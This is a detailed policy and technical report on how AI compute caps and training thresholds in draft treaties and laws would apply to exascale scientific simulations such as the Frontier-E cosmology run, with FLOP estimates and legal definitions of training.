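# Telling AI training apart from scientific supercomputing under compute caps

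## Compute caps, simulation and AI training

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train an AI model. Such caps exist so far only in proposals. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. Enacted laws have instead set compute thresholds. A developer whose model passes a threshold must take steps such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangers, and may then continue.

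Either kind of rule must define which operations count as training, because large computers also do other work. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, run simulations, which solve equations written by people to compute how a system such as an exploding star or an ageing nuclear warhead behaves. The biggest of these simulations use as many operations as some proposed caps allow, and the same machines can train neural networks. Capping every operation they perform would block large physics simulations without improving safety, while exempting the machines entirely would leave some of the world's largest computers open to AI training.

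### Why regulators count operations

Anyone who has the plan for a training run can estimate its training compute, the total number of operations that go into training the model, before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give this as one of the main attractions of the measure. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because it rises with cost, a high threshold would not affect small developers. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main run starts that it will cross a threshold.

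The number of operations used to train a model has some bearing on what the finished model can do. As developers put more operations into a language model, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a fairly regular curve known as a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs reach lower losses. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm.

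Each link in that chain is imprecise. Erben and colleagues warn that the first link has weakened, because developers now also improve models by training them further after the main run and by letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on that further training. Heim and Koessler accept that some high-compute models may be harmless and some low-compute ones dangerous, so they want thresholds to serve as a first filter, followed by a closer look at the model itself.

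All of this evidence concerns operations that end up shaping a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A jet engine simulation produces no trained model, so scaling laws do not apply to it, and it does not improve any AI system however many operations it takes. The case for capping training therefore gives no reason to cap simulation. Most people who have considered the question want simulation out of scope for this reason, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes it.

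### Amounts, speeds and number formats

Adding or multiplying two non-whole numbers is a floating-point operation. FLOP refers to the number of these operations, and FLOP/s to speed, the number a machine performs each second. Some papers, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), write the speed as FLOPS, which differs from FLOP by only one letter. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

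Caps limit total computation, but who could break them depends on how fast their hardware is. The MIRI draft uses both measures, and would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, 989 trillion FLOP/s. Sixteen of those chips at full speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the lowest total in the draft, and two years to reach 10^24, the highest.

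The figure of 989 trillion applies only to the FP16 number format. A format's name gives the number of bits used to store each number. FP64 keeps about 16 decimal digits, FP32 about seven, FP16 about three and FP8 barely one. Simulations traditionally use FP64 because they repeatedly subtract nearly equal numbers, which cancels the leading digits, and because small errors can grow over hundreds of thousands of steps. Training can use much less precise numbers because each adjustment to the parameters is already a rough estimate from a sample of the data, and most training now runs in 16 bits or fewer. Chip designers have followed the demand for low-precision arithmetic. An H100 performs about 34 trillion FLOP/s in FP64, a twenty-ninth of its FP16 speed, and roughly twice its FP16 speed in FP8.

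The format is thus only a hint about what a machine is doing, because some simulation codes do part of their work in FP32 or lower, and AI models can be trained in FP64, though more slowly. The format can also affect the operation count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation as one, whatever its format. The MIRI draft converts operations to their FP16 equivalent wherever that gives the higher total, so one FP64 operation could count as four FP16 operations.

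### The threshold values

Five figures come up often, each ten times the one before. The last column of the table gives each as a number of A100 chips running at full speed for a week, using Heim and Koessler's calculation.

| FLOP | Source of the rule | What happens above the figure | Ban or duty | A100s for a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft treaty | The developer reports the run in advance, US and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and an international body may monitor it | Duty, with a veto | 53 |
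| 10^23 | MIRI draft treaty | No further training of an already trained model | Ban | 530 |
| 10^23 | EU, Commission guidelines | A model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose AI model; its provider owes documentation and a copyright policy | Duty | 530 |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft treaty | No training run at all | Ban | 5,300 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents | Duty | 53,000 |
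| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 (2023; revoked January 2025) | The developer reported the run, its security measures and its safety tests to the government | Duty, no longer in force | 530,000 |
| 10^26 | State laws in California and New York | Large developers owe safety and reporting duties | Duty | 530,000 |

The EU term "general-purpose AI model" roughly means a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines that set the lower EU figure are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. In the United States, the 10^26 threshold is still used, although the federal order that introduced it is no longer in force. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as the standard that has emerged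 for additional scrutiny.

The bans apply at compute levels far below the thresholds for most of the duties, and below much of the training that companies already do. The MIRI draft puts the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so its ban would have stopped both. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

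These figures are also likely to change. Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 takes in too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Holding capability fixed would instead require lowering the threshold over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 would have to drop to 10^23 in about two years to keep stopping the same models. (The draft agreement would restrict research on algorithms partly to avoid this.) Physics simulations don't need fewer operations when language models do, so each cut in the cap puts more simulations above it. The definition of AI training therefore matters a lot at 10^23, though it hardly matters at 10^26.

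*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them base their obligations on training compute and none on inference, the running of a finished model. So the legal question for any very large computation is whether it is training.

### A simulation and a training run, step by step

Take air flowing over a wing. The physics is known beforehand: the Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the nineteenth century, give the change in a fluid's velocity at each point from the pressure, the viscosity and the motion of the fluid around it. A computer cannot store a continuous flow, so the programmer divides the space around the wing into a grid of cells and keeps a few numbers for each cell, such as velocity and pressure. The program replaces the derivatives in the equations with differences between neighbouring cells. For the effect of viscosity alone, in one dimension,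 that gives

u_new(i) = u(i) + Δt · ν · [u(i+1) − 2u(i) + u(i−1)] / Δx²

where u(i) is the velocity in cell i, Δx the width of a cell, ν the viscosity and Δt a short step of time. The computer applies the full version of this rule to every cell, which carries the whole flow forward by Δt, and then starts again from the new values. At the end it writes out a field, the velocity and pressure in every cell, and an engineer can work out the lift from it. A different wing needs a new run.

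The total computation is the number of cells times the number of steps times the operations per cell at each step. A grid with 1,000 cells along each side has a billion cells, so a program that takes 100,000 steps at 1,000 operations per cell uses 10^17 FLOP, far below any threshold. Halving the width of the cells gives eight times as many. The time step usually has to halve too, because the flow should not cross much more than one cell per step, so the total computation rises sixteenfold. After four halvings, simulating the same wing takes nearly 7 × 10^21 FLOP, just short of the lowest figure in the table.

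Nobody has an equation for English, so a language model has to come about differently. The developer starts with a neural network whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers, and with a very large body of text. The computer takes a batch of the text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and multiplies the arrays of numbers that stand for the tokens by arrays of weights, layer after layer, until it has a set of probabilities for the next token (the forward pass). It compares these with the token that really came next and gets a single number, the loss L. Then it works backwards through the layers to find how L would change if each weight changed slightly. This is the gradient, and it sets the correction:

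w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight and η, the learning rate, keeps the correction small. The computer repeats the cycle with each new batch, often for weeks. The result is a file of weights that people can later use for questions nobody had in mind during training.

Training a common type of language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which requires 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

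The two update rules look alike. In both, the computer takes a large array of numbers, calculates a correction from the current values, applies a small multiple of it and repeats. The correction comes from a law of nature in simulation and from the model's errors on data in training. The final array holds the state of one particular flow in simulation and a reusable set of parameters in training. An operation count captures neither difference. Both jobs consist largely of multiplications and additions on arrays, which graphics processors do well, and both run on the same chips.

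The Commission's method for estimating training compute from hardware does not depend on what the chips were computing. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. For one language model that used 370,000 hours of H100 time at an assumed 50% utilisation, it gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The figure would be the same for a flow simulation in FP16 that kept the chips equally busy. For one in FP64, it would be about 2 × 10^22, or four times that after conversion to FP16. That would be above the level at which the MIRI draft requires inspectors if the operations were training.

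### Two ways to get the definition wrong

A compute threshold alone cannot separate AI training from scientific simulation, so the rules also need to define AI training. Heim and Koessler note that a threshold set too low covers too much and one set too high covers too little. The same is true of a definition at any given threshold. If it is too broad, it covers harmless simulation, and a climate group needs a permit for a run that could never have produced an AI model. If it is too narrow, it misses some AI training, either because the drafters failed to foresee a method or because someone arranged the work to fall outside the wording.

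The notes to the MIRI draft raise both worries. They say its definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and should not cover things like spellcheckers, but they also warn that a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards new kinds of AI that do not technically meet the definition. Erben and colleagues see the same pressure in the EU's rules, where each definition gives developers a reason to build systems that comply on paper.

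The harm from misclassifying a run depends on whether the rule imposes a duty or a ban. A simulation wrongly covered by a duty creates paperwork, and the regulator can drop the matter once someone explains what the run was for. A ban would end the experiment. Missing a training run is also more serious under a ban. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as pragmatic compromises that draw sharp lines across continuously varying risks, and such a compromise can still work with a few models on the wrong side. The MIRI draft rests on the belief that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone, and someone who holds that belief will accept disrupting many physicists' work to avoid missing one disguised training run.

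## How many operations exascale simulations use

An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 FP64 operations per second (1 exaFLOP/s). At that speed, a machine performs 10^23 FLOP in a little more than a day, enough to pass the lower thresholds. Most simulation programs run far below that speed, even on exascale machines, so they don't always pass those thresholds. Few of the scientists who write these programs publish how many operations they used.

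### The speed of the machines

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) summarizes a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers and gives each machine's results on up to three benchmarks. High Performance Linpack (HPL), which determines the ranking, has the machine solve a huge set of linear equations in FP64. The machine's speed is the number of operations the method needs divided by the time it took. High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) also solves linear equations in FP64, but their structure is closer to that of a typical simulation. HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem as HPL but does most of the arithmetic in lower precision. A machine's peak speed is the speed it would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time.

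Five machines on the list are exascale. The speeds below are in exaFLOP/s.

| Machine | Location | FP64 peak | HPL | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 2.736 | 2.198 | 0.0220 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | Livermore, California | 2.821 | 1.809 | 0.0174 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 2.056 | 1.353 | 0.0141 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | 1.980 | 1.012 | 0.0056 | 11.6 |
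| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | 1.226 | 1.000 | no result | 7.92 |

These June 2026 results still stand. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), no machine in the top ten changed rank or gained speed in the November list. The ranking covers only machines whose owners submit a result, so there may be others. LineShine was already the fastest when it first appeared on the list in June 2026.

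Dividing each threshold by the HPL speed gives the time that a whole machine would need to reach it.

| FLOP | LineShine | El Capitan | Frontier | Aurora | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.3 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^23 | 13 hours | 15 hours | 21 hours | 27 hours | 28 hours |
| 10^24 | 5.3 days | 6.4 days | 8.6 days | 11.4 days | 11.6 days |
| 10^25 | 53 days | 64 days | 86 days | 114 days | 116 days |
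| 10^26 | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 2.3 years | 3.1 years | 3.2 years |

On these figures, El Capitan or Frontier would pass 10^24 operations, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, in about a week if simulations ran at HPL speed, but they run slower.

### Why real programs run slower

HPL suits the hardware unusually well because it spends nearly all its time multiplying large, dense matrices, which are tables of numbers with hardly any zeros. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on only 2n² numbers, so a chip can reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory.

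A simulation on a grid reuses data much less. In the viscosity formula from the wing example, the new velocity in a cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours. The matrix for such a rule is "sparse", meaning that almost all its entries are zero, and the program does one multiplication and one addition with each non-zero entry before it needs the next. The chip therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory. HPCG imitates this situation, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes HPCG as closer to the data-heavy patterns of real applications than a test of raw arithmetic speed.

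An H100 reads at most about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. Each non-zero entry of a sparse FP64 matrix takes 8 bytes, plus typically 4 more to record its position, and the chip does two operations with it. Memory therefore limits the chip to roughly 0.56 trillion FLOP/s, under 2% of the 34 trillion it can do in FP64. Waiting for data from other chips slows it further. On HPCG, Frontier and El Capitan achieve about 1% of their HPL speeds, and Aurora about 0.6%. At its HPCG speed, Frontier would need 8 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, 82 days to reach 10^23 and 2.3 years to reach 10^24.

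Programmers try hard to get around this limit. *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale* (2025), a study of tsunami warning for the Cascadia fault zone off the North American coast, uses a software library that stores a small amount of data for each unknown instead of the full matrix, which makes the program orders of magnitude faster. A better method can also reduce the number of operations needed to simulate the same physics. Two teams simulating the same wave may therefore fall on different sides of a threshold, with the less efficient code above it.

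The HPL and HPCG benchmarks give a hundredfold range for the number of operations a simulation might perform in an hour. Narrowing that range requires records of actual runs.

### The Frontier-E cosmology run

The best documented large run is Frontier-E, which simulates how matter in the universe gathered into galaxies and galaxy clusters. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) reports that it follows four trillion particles, half representing dark matter and half ordinary gas, in a cube about 15.3 billion light-years on a side. Nine months later, *OpenCosmo* (2026), a paper on a public portal for such data, still called it the largest simulation of its type.

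The program advances the simulated universe in 625 large time steps. In each one, it first computes the gravity between distant regions on a grid in FP64. It then computes the forces between nearby particles, including gas pressure, in FP32, which may take thousands of smaller steps in crowded regions. The run used 9,000 of Frontier's 9,408 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) for 196 hours.

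To measure the speed, the team read the chips' counters of FP32 operations in one of the eight processes on each node and scaled up the count. The part of the program that computes the physics sustained 0.42 exaFLOP/s, with a peak of 0.51. The sustained speed is 24% of those nodes' theoretical FP32 maximum of 1.72 exaFLOP/s, much more than HPCG would suggest. The program sorts nearby particles into clumps of a few hundred and computes the force between every particle in one clump and every particle in the next, so the chip reuses each number many times, much as it does in HPL.

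At 0.42 exaFLOP/s for 196 hours, Frontier-E would have used 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The true total is probably somewhat lower. The team measured that rate early in the simulated history, when matter was spread evenly and every node had about the same amount of work. Later, matter collapsed into dense clusters, and nodes with little to compute had to wait for the busy ones. The physics also took only about 83% of the running time, with the rest spent on analysis, file writing and other overheads. Counting only that 83% at the measured rate gives 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Frontier-E very probably still exceeded 10^23 FLOP, since staying below it would have required an average speed under 0.14 exaFLOP/s over the full 196 hours, a third of the measured rate.

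The team also ran a version of the same size with gravity and no gas, which finished in just under 12 hours. If it ran at the same speed, it used about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, just over the lowest figure in the MIRI draft. By that estimate, the simulation with gas used about 16 times as many operations, well past the draft's next figure.

### Runs on El Capitan

Published runs on El Capitan are harder to convert into totals. *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) reports tests of a nuclear-physics program during a six-hour session on the entire machine. At the peak speed of 2.79 exaFLOP/s that the paper gives, six hours allows at most 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP. The team split the session into many jobs of different sizes, so no single calculation came near that total. The limit applies only to FP64, and the program could have performed more operations if it did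 part of its arithmetic in FP32 or FP16, as many physics codes now do.

Soon after these tests, El Capitan moved to classified work, and the team now uses Tuolumne, an unclassified sister machine. Outsiders' knowledge of simulations on El Capitan therefore comes largely from short sessions before the move. The machine is mainly used to simulate nuclear warheads, and there is no public record of how many operations those simulations use. They could run longer than any simulation in the open literature.

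Even open papers often leave out the total number of operations. *Exascale Implicit Kinetic Plasma Simulations on El Capitan* (2025), which simulates the charged gas around planets, gives a projected speed. The team counted the FP64 operations in one cycle of the program on one node, multiplied by the number of nodes, and corrected for the efficiency lost at larger scale. *Exascale-ready HemeLB for large-eddy simulation of full-human arterial blood flow* (2026) reports no FLOP figures. It counts site updates, each of which recalculates the blood flow at one grid point, and its largest test has 39 billion points. If each update took 300 operations, a plausible figure for this kind of program, 10^22 FLOP would correspond to about 850 million time steps on that grid. Someone who knew the code could replace the guess of 300 with a measured number, but the team had no reason to publish one.

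Conventions for counting operations also differ. Frontiere and colleagues count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, which is usual, but count a function such as a sine or an exponential as one, although a chip needs several steps to compute it. These differences matter little for a simulation far from a threshold. They would matter for one near a threshold if the law required its owners to show that they were below it, or to report the run before claiming an exemption.

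### How the counting rule changes the totals

All the totals so far count every operation once, as the European Commission does. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* keeps MIRI's rule of converting to FP16 wherever that gives a higher total. It is a version of the MIRI treaty published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders.

The draft does not spell out the conversion for operation totals, but it does give a formula for the capacity of chips, called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

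TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add pairs that a chip performs per second, in trillions. An H100 performs 495 trillion pairs per second in FP16, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The formula weights each operation by its number of bits. Assuming that the same weighting applies to operation totals, one FP64 operation counts as four FP16 operations and one FP32 operation as two. An FP8 operation would count as half, but the higher of the raw and converted figures applies, so it still counts as one. The conversion can only raise a total, and it raises the totals of FP64 simulations the most.

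| Run | How the estimate works | Each operation counted once | FP16-equivalent by bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-E, gas and gravity | Early measured speed (FP32) for 196 hours | up to 3.0 × 10^23 | up to 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Gravity-only version | Same speed assumed, for 12 hours | about 1.8 × 10^22 | about 3.6 × 10^22 |
| Nuclear-physics session on El Capitan | Peak FP64 speed for 6 hours | below 6.0 × 10^22 | below 2.4 × 10^23 |

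None of these runs reaches 10^24 operations, with or without the conversion. The El Capitan session could pass 10^23 once converted, but only if the machine averaged more than about 40% of its peak speed over the full six hours. The HPL benchmark reaches 64% of peak on El Capitan, while Frontier-E, a well-tuned simulation, reached 24% of the FP32 peak on Frontier.

"Equivalent" could also mean the number of FP16 operations that the same chip could have done in the same time. An H100 is 29 times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, and about 15 times as fast as in FP32. If Frontier-E had run on H100s, its total under this reading would be around 4 × 10^24, four times the level at which the draft bans training. The same simulation would have a lower total on a chip with a smaller speed gap between formats. The draft probably means conversion by bit length, which gives the same total on every chip and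 matches the draft's own formula, but a real treaty would have to specify this.

HPL-MxP measures how fast the machines run at low precision, including the work of correcting the low-precision answer until it is as accurate as an FP64 one. El Capitan runs 9.2 times as fast on it as on HPL, Aurora 11.5 times and Frontier 8.4 times. The HPL-MxP results are the best available guide to how quickly these machines could perform operations in AI training, though a real training run would be slower than a benchmark. At HPL-MxP speed, El Capitan reaches 10^24 FLOP in 17 hours, 10^25 in a week and 10^26 in 69 days. At HPL speed, it would take 1.8 years to reach 10^26.

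Counting each FP64 operation as four FP16 operations does not close that gap. At HPL speed, El Capitan would accumulate 7.2 exaFLOP/s in FP16-equivalents, less than half the 16.7 it reaches on HPL-MxP. LineShine is an exception. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), it uses only general-purpose processors, which is largely why low precision speeds it up just 3.6 times. After conversion, an FP64 simulation on LineShine would accumulate 8.8 exaFLOP/s, more than the 7.92 it reaches in low precision, so a physics simulation would approach a cap sooner than AI-style arithmetic would.

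The annotated draft would require monitoring of all five machines, whatever they compute, because it covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and lists "every supercomputer" among its examples. El Capitan's HPL-MxP speed corresponds to about 17,000 H100-equivalents. Large AI data centres are much bigger. ITPro, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that the two largest have a combined 2.1 million H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 13 hours at full speed.

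### Which thresholds a simulation can cross

Frontier-E's early speed is a reasonable guide to how fast a well-tuned program can run on a whole exascale machine. At 0.42 exaFLOP/s, 10^22 FLOP takes under seven hours and 10^23 takes just under three days. A single run can exceed both of the lower figures, and at least one has. A memory-limited program running near HPCG speed would need more than a week for 10^22 and nearly three months for 10^23, so most such runs stay below those figures.

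Reaching 10^24 operations would take 27 days at Frontier-E's speed, or 14 if the rule counts each FP32 operation twice. That is a long time to give one project all of Frontier, but only two to four times what Frontier-E received. The obstacles are mostly scheduling and reliability. Frontiere and colleagues note that machines of this size are typically interrupted every few hours, and their program saved 150 to 180 trillion bytes after each of its 625 steps so that it could restart. A month-long simulation would save its progress the same way. The cap may also be lowered to keep pace with better AI algorithms, and if it fell to 10^23, a repeat of Frontier-E would exceed it.

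For 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the relevant quantity is a whole machine's output over a year. Frontier's yearly output depends on its speed and on how operations are counted.

| Speed held all year on Frontier | Each operation counted once | FP16-equivalent by bit length |
|---|---|---|
| HPL (FP64) | 4.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Frontier-E's early speed (FP32) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| HPCG (FP64) | 4.4 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 |

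A year of well-tuned simulation on an exascale machine would pass 10^25 operations, and only a year at HPL speed, with every FP64 operation counted four times, would pass 10^26. No single project gets the machine for a year, because many research groups share it. These figures matter only if a regulator adds runs together, and simulation projects often involve many related runs. Climate scientists, for example, run the same model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the forecasts spread. Each run could fall below 10^23 operations, while the full set might exceed that threshold many times over.

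## How laws and draft treaties define training

Frontier-E used perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, more than the thresholds in several laws and draft treaties. Whether these texts would have covered it depends on their wording. They contain two kinds of rule. A run rule applies when someone uses more than a given number of operations for a stated activity, usually training a model. A cluster rule applies when someone owns hardware above a given speed.

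The test case is a simulation with no learned component, in which the program only solves equations that people wrote. Traditional weather forecasting is a harder example than cosmology because officials act on forecasts, and some definitions of AI depend on whether a system's output influences the world.

### Whether a simulation counts as AI

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* on AI (Federal Register, 2023) is no longer in force, but the Commerce Department copied several of its definitions into a proposed regulation. The order defines an AI model as part of an information system that "implements AI technology" and uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning ..." to turn inputs into outputs.

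On its own, the part about techniques covers almost every program. A flow simulation uses computational techniques to calculate a velocity for every cell from the shape of a wing and the speed of the air, and a payroll program uses them too. Machine learning is only one of three options, so a program that doesn't use it can still qualify.

That leaves only the words "implements AI technology" to narrow the scope. The order takes its definition of AI from an older US statute, which describes a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. A weather simulation arguably fits, because forecasters set its objective and a city may evacuate when it predicts the path of a hurricane.

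The rest of the definition may exclude traditional physics simulations. It describes AI systems as perceiving environments, abstracting those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and using the models to formulate options. A traditional simulation lacks the second step because people worked out its model by hand. But it is unclear whether a system must do all of this to count as AI or whether the sentence only describes what AI systems usually do. If it is only a description, the weather code may still count as AI.

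One draft treaty removes even that defence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), written by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, defines AI as any of six things, "together or separately". The sixth closely follows the American definition, but covers systems that abstract their perceptions into models automatically "or manually". On a literal reading, physicists who derive equations from observations and type them into a program are building the model manually. The hurricane simulation would then be AI, as would many other simulations whose predictions people act on.

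The MIRI draft defines AI more vaguely. The annotated version on If Anyone Builds It defines it as any computational system whose tasks require "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions", whether in the physical world, in society or on computer networks. The draft leaves unclear whether a task requires cognition if people once needed thought to do it, or only if a machine needs thought to do it. Weather forecasting was skilled human work before computers did it, but a computer model updates the velocity in a grid cell using only multiplication and addition, which hardly seems like cognition.

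MIRI adapted this definition from Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. A broad definition does little harm in a bill that protects employees who report problems, since at worst it protects a few too many people. In the draft treaty, the same words help determine what is banned and when a developer's motive is presumed. AI development that breaks the draft's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A laboratory would face that presumption if a regulator mistook its simulation for AI development.

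California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also defines AI models broadly. According to Data Privacy + Cybersecurity Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), a computer system counts as an AI model under the law if it can use incoming information to reach decisions or produce responses. A simulation responds to its inputs in much the same sense.

So the definitions of AI do not reliably exclude scientific simulations from regulation. They mostly come from texts about discrimination, research funding or whistleblowing, where nobody had reason to consider whether the definition covered a climate model.

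### What the word "trained" excludes

Executive Order 14110 required reports on "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It did not define training, but it implied a meaning when it defined machine learning as techniques that can "train AI algorithms to improve performance at a task based on data".

A simulation program does not improve as it runs. After 100,000 steps, it simulates air exactly as well as it did at the start, and an engineer who reruns it with the same inputs gets essentially the same answer. Even on the loosest reading of "AI model", the operations go into running the program, so the simulation resembles inference, the use of a finished model. *Beyond Training* found that no existing regime bases its obligations on inference.

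The word "trained," at least in its ordinary sense, therefore excludes the simulation. The order's main threshold would also have excluded it, since even a full year of simulation on Frontier at Frontier-E's early speed would stay well below that level.

The order also had a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic sequences of viruses. An exascale simulation can pass 10^23 too, so only the order's wording excluded it. For example, a program that simulates how a protein folds starts from the protein's sequence, but it didn't qualify because the lower threshold also applied only to trained models, and the program only calculates the forces between atoms.

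The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further and wrote the clearest American definition of training. Its proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) describes training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including the main run and later adjustments such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The definition excludes plain simulation because nothing in the program learns and the equations don't come from data.

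The BIS proposal is inconsistent about which training runs must be reported. Its discussion section describes the trigger as a training run for a "dual-use foundation model", a term that covers only broad and potentially dangerous models. The regulation itself would apply to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A group that trained a specialised weather model on that scale would therefore have to notify BIS under the regulation, but not under the discussion section's description. Neither version would cover a physics simulation.

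CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, complained that the terms "training" and "training run" were unclear, and asked BIS to list the kinds of activity that companies would not have to report. It did not propose any entries, though simulation would have been an obvious one. The question became less urgent a few months later, when an order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the BIS proposal.

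MIRI's definition is the most technical. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. "Any computational process" covers all computation, but "optimizes" excludes most simulations, which calculate how a system changes over time without searching for the best value of anything.

Some engineering work does optimise, however. An engineer might have a program simulate 1,000 wings, changing the shape a little each time to reduce drag. This is a search method, and it improves a set of numbers, but the draft's definition covers only changes to "an AI's parameters", which it explains as specifications of how information passes through a neural network, such as its weights. The numbers that describe a wing are not parameters in this sense, and neither are the viscosity and cell width in a flow simulation,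 which stay fixed anyway.

Explaining "parameters" in terms of neural networks makes the definition less likely to cover physicists' work, but it fits poorly with MIRI's purpose. The notes to the draft defend its broad definition of AI because researchers might turn to methods outside machine learning. Someone who built a capable AI without a neural network could then argue that it had no "parameters" in the draft's sense, and that tuning it was not a training run. MIRI would have to loosen the explanation to close that gap, and the definition might then cover the wing search again.

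Miotti's draft prohibits developing, possessing or using AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, it requires safeguards such as third-party audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Both thresholds depend on the compute "required to develop" the system, and the draft defines compute as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI. It has no rule for runs based on the word "training".

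Those choices leave simulations open to being counted, which the other texts avoid. If the hurricane code is AI because people built its model manually, the operations spent running it may count towards its total. At Frontier-E's early speed, a program on Frontier passes 10^21 operations in about 40 minutes. The physicist could best reply that running a finished code is not developing it, which seems the more natural reading of "required to develop". But someone would still have to make that argument, under a treaty that prohibits even possessing a system above the upper figure. Miotti clearly had large AI models in mind, and adding the word "train" would have removed most of the doubt.

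How each text counts operations can also matter once a run is in scope. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting other formats. Read literally, this definition includes the FP32 arithmetic in Frontier-E but not the 16-bit arithmetic in most AI training. Executive Order 14110 counted integer operations as well as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment only stores a value, so a literal count for a memory-bound simulation would exceed the totals that scientists normally publish. BIS followed the convention of counting a combined multiplication and addition as two operations.

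### Tests for general ability

Under several laws, coverage also depends on how broad a trained model's abilities are. Such tests further protect plain simulation, which usually falls outside the laws already, but they matter more for scientific models that learn from data.

Executive Order 14110 defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on "broad data", contained at least tens of billions of parameters, applied across a wide range of contexts, and showed "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", among other dangers. Some of these conditions would not separate training from simulation on their own. The cosmology simulation Frontier-E tracks four trillion particles, each with a position and a velocity, so a test based on how many numbers a program holds would put it far above the parameter threshold. A warhead simulation on El Capitan performs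 well at a task with obvious risks to security. The requirements for broad data and a wide range of contexts exclude both programs, since a cosmology code, for example, can only do cosmology.

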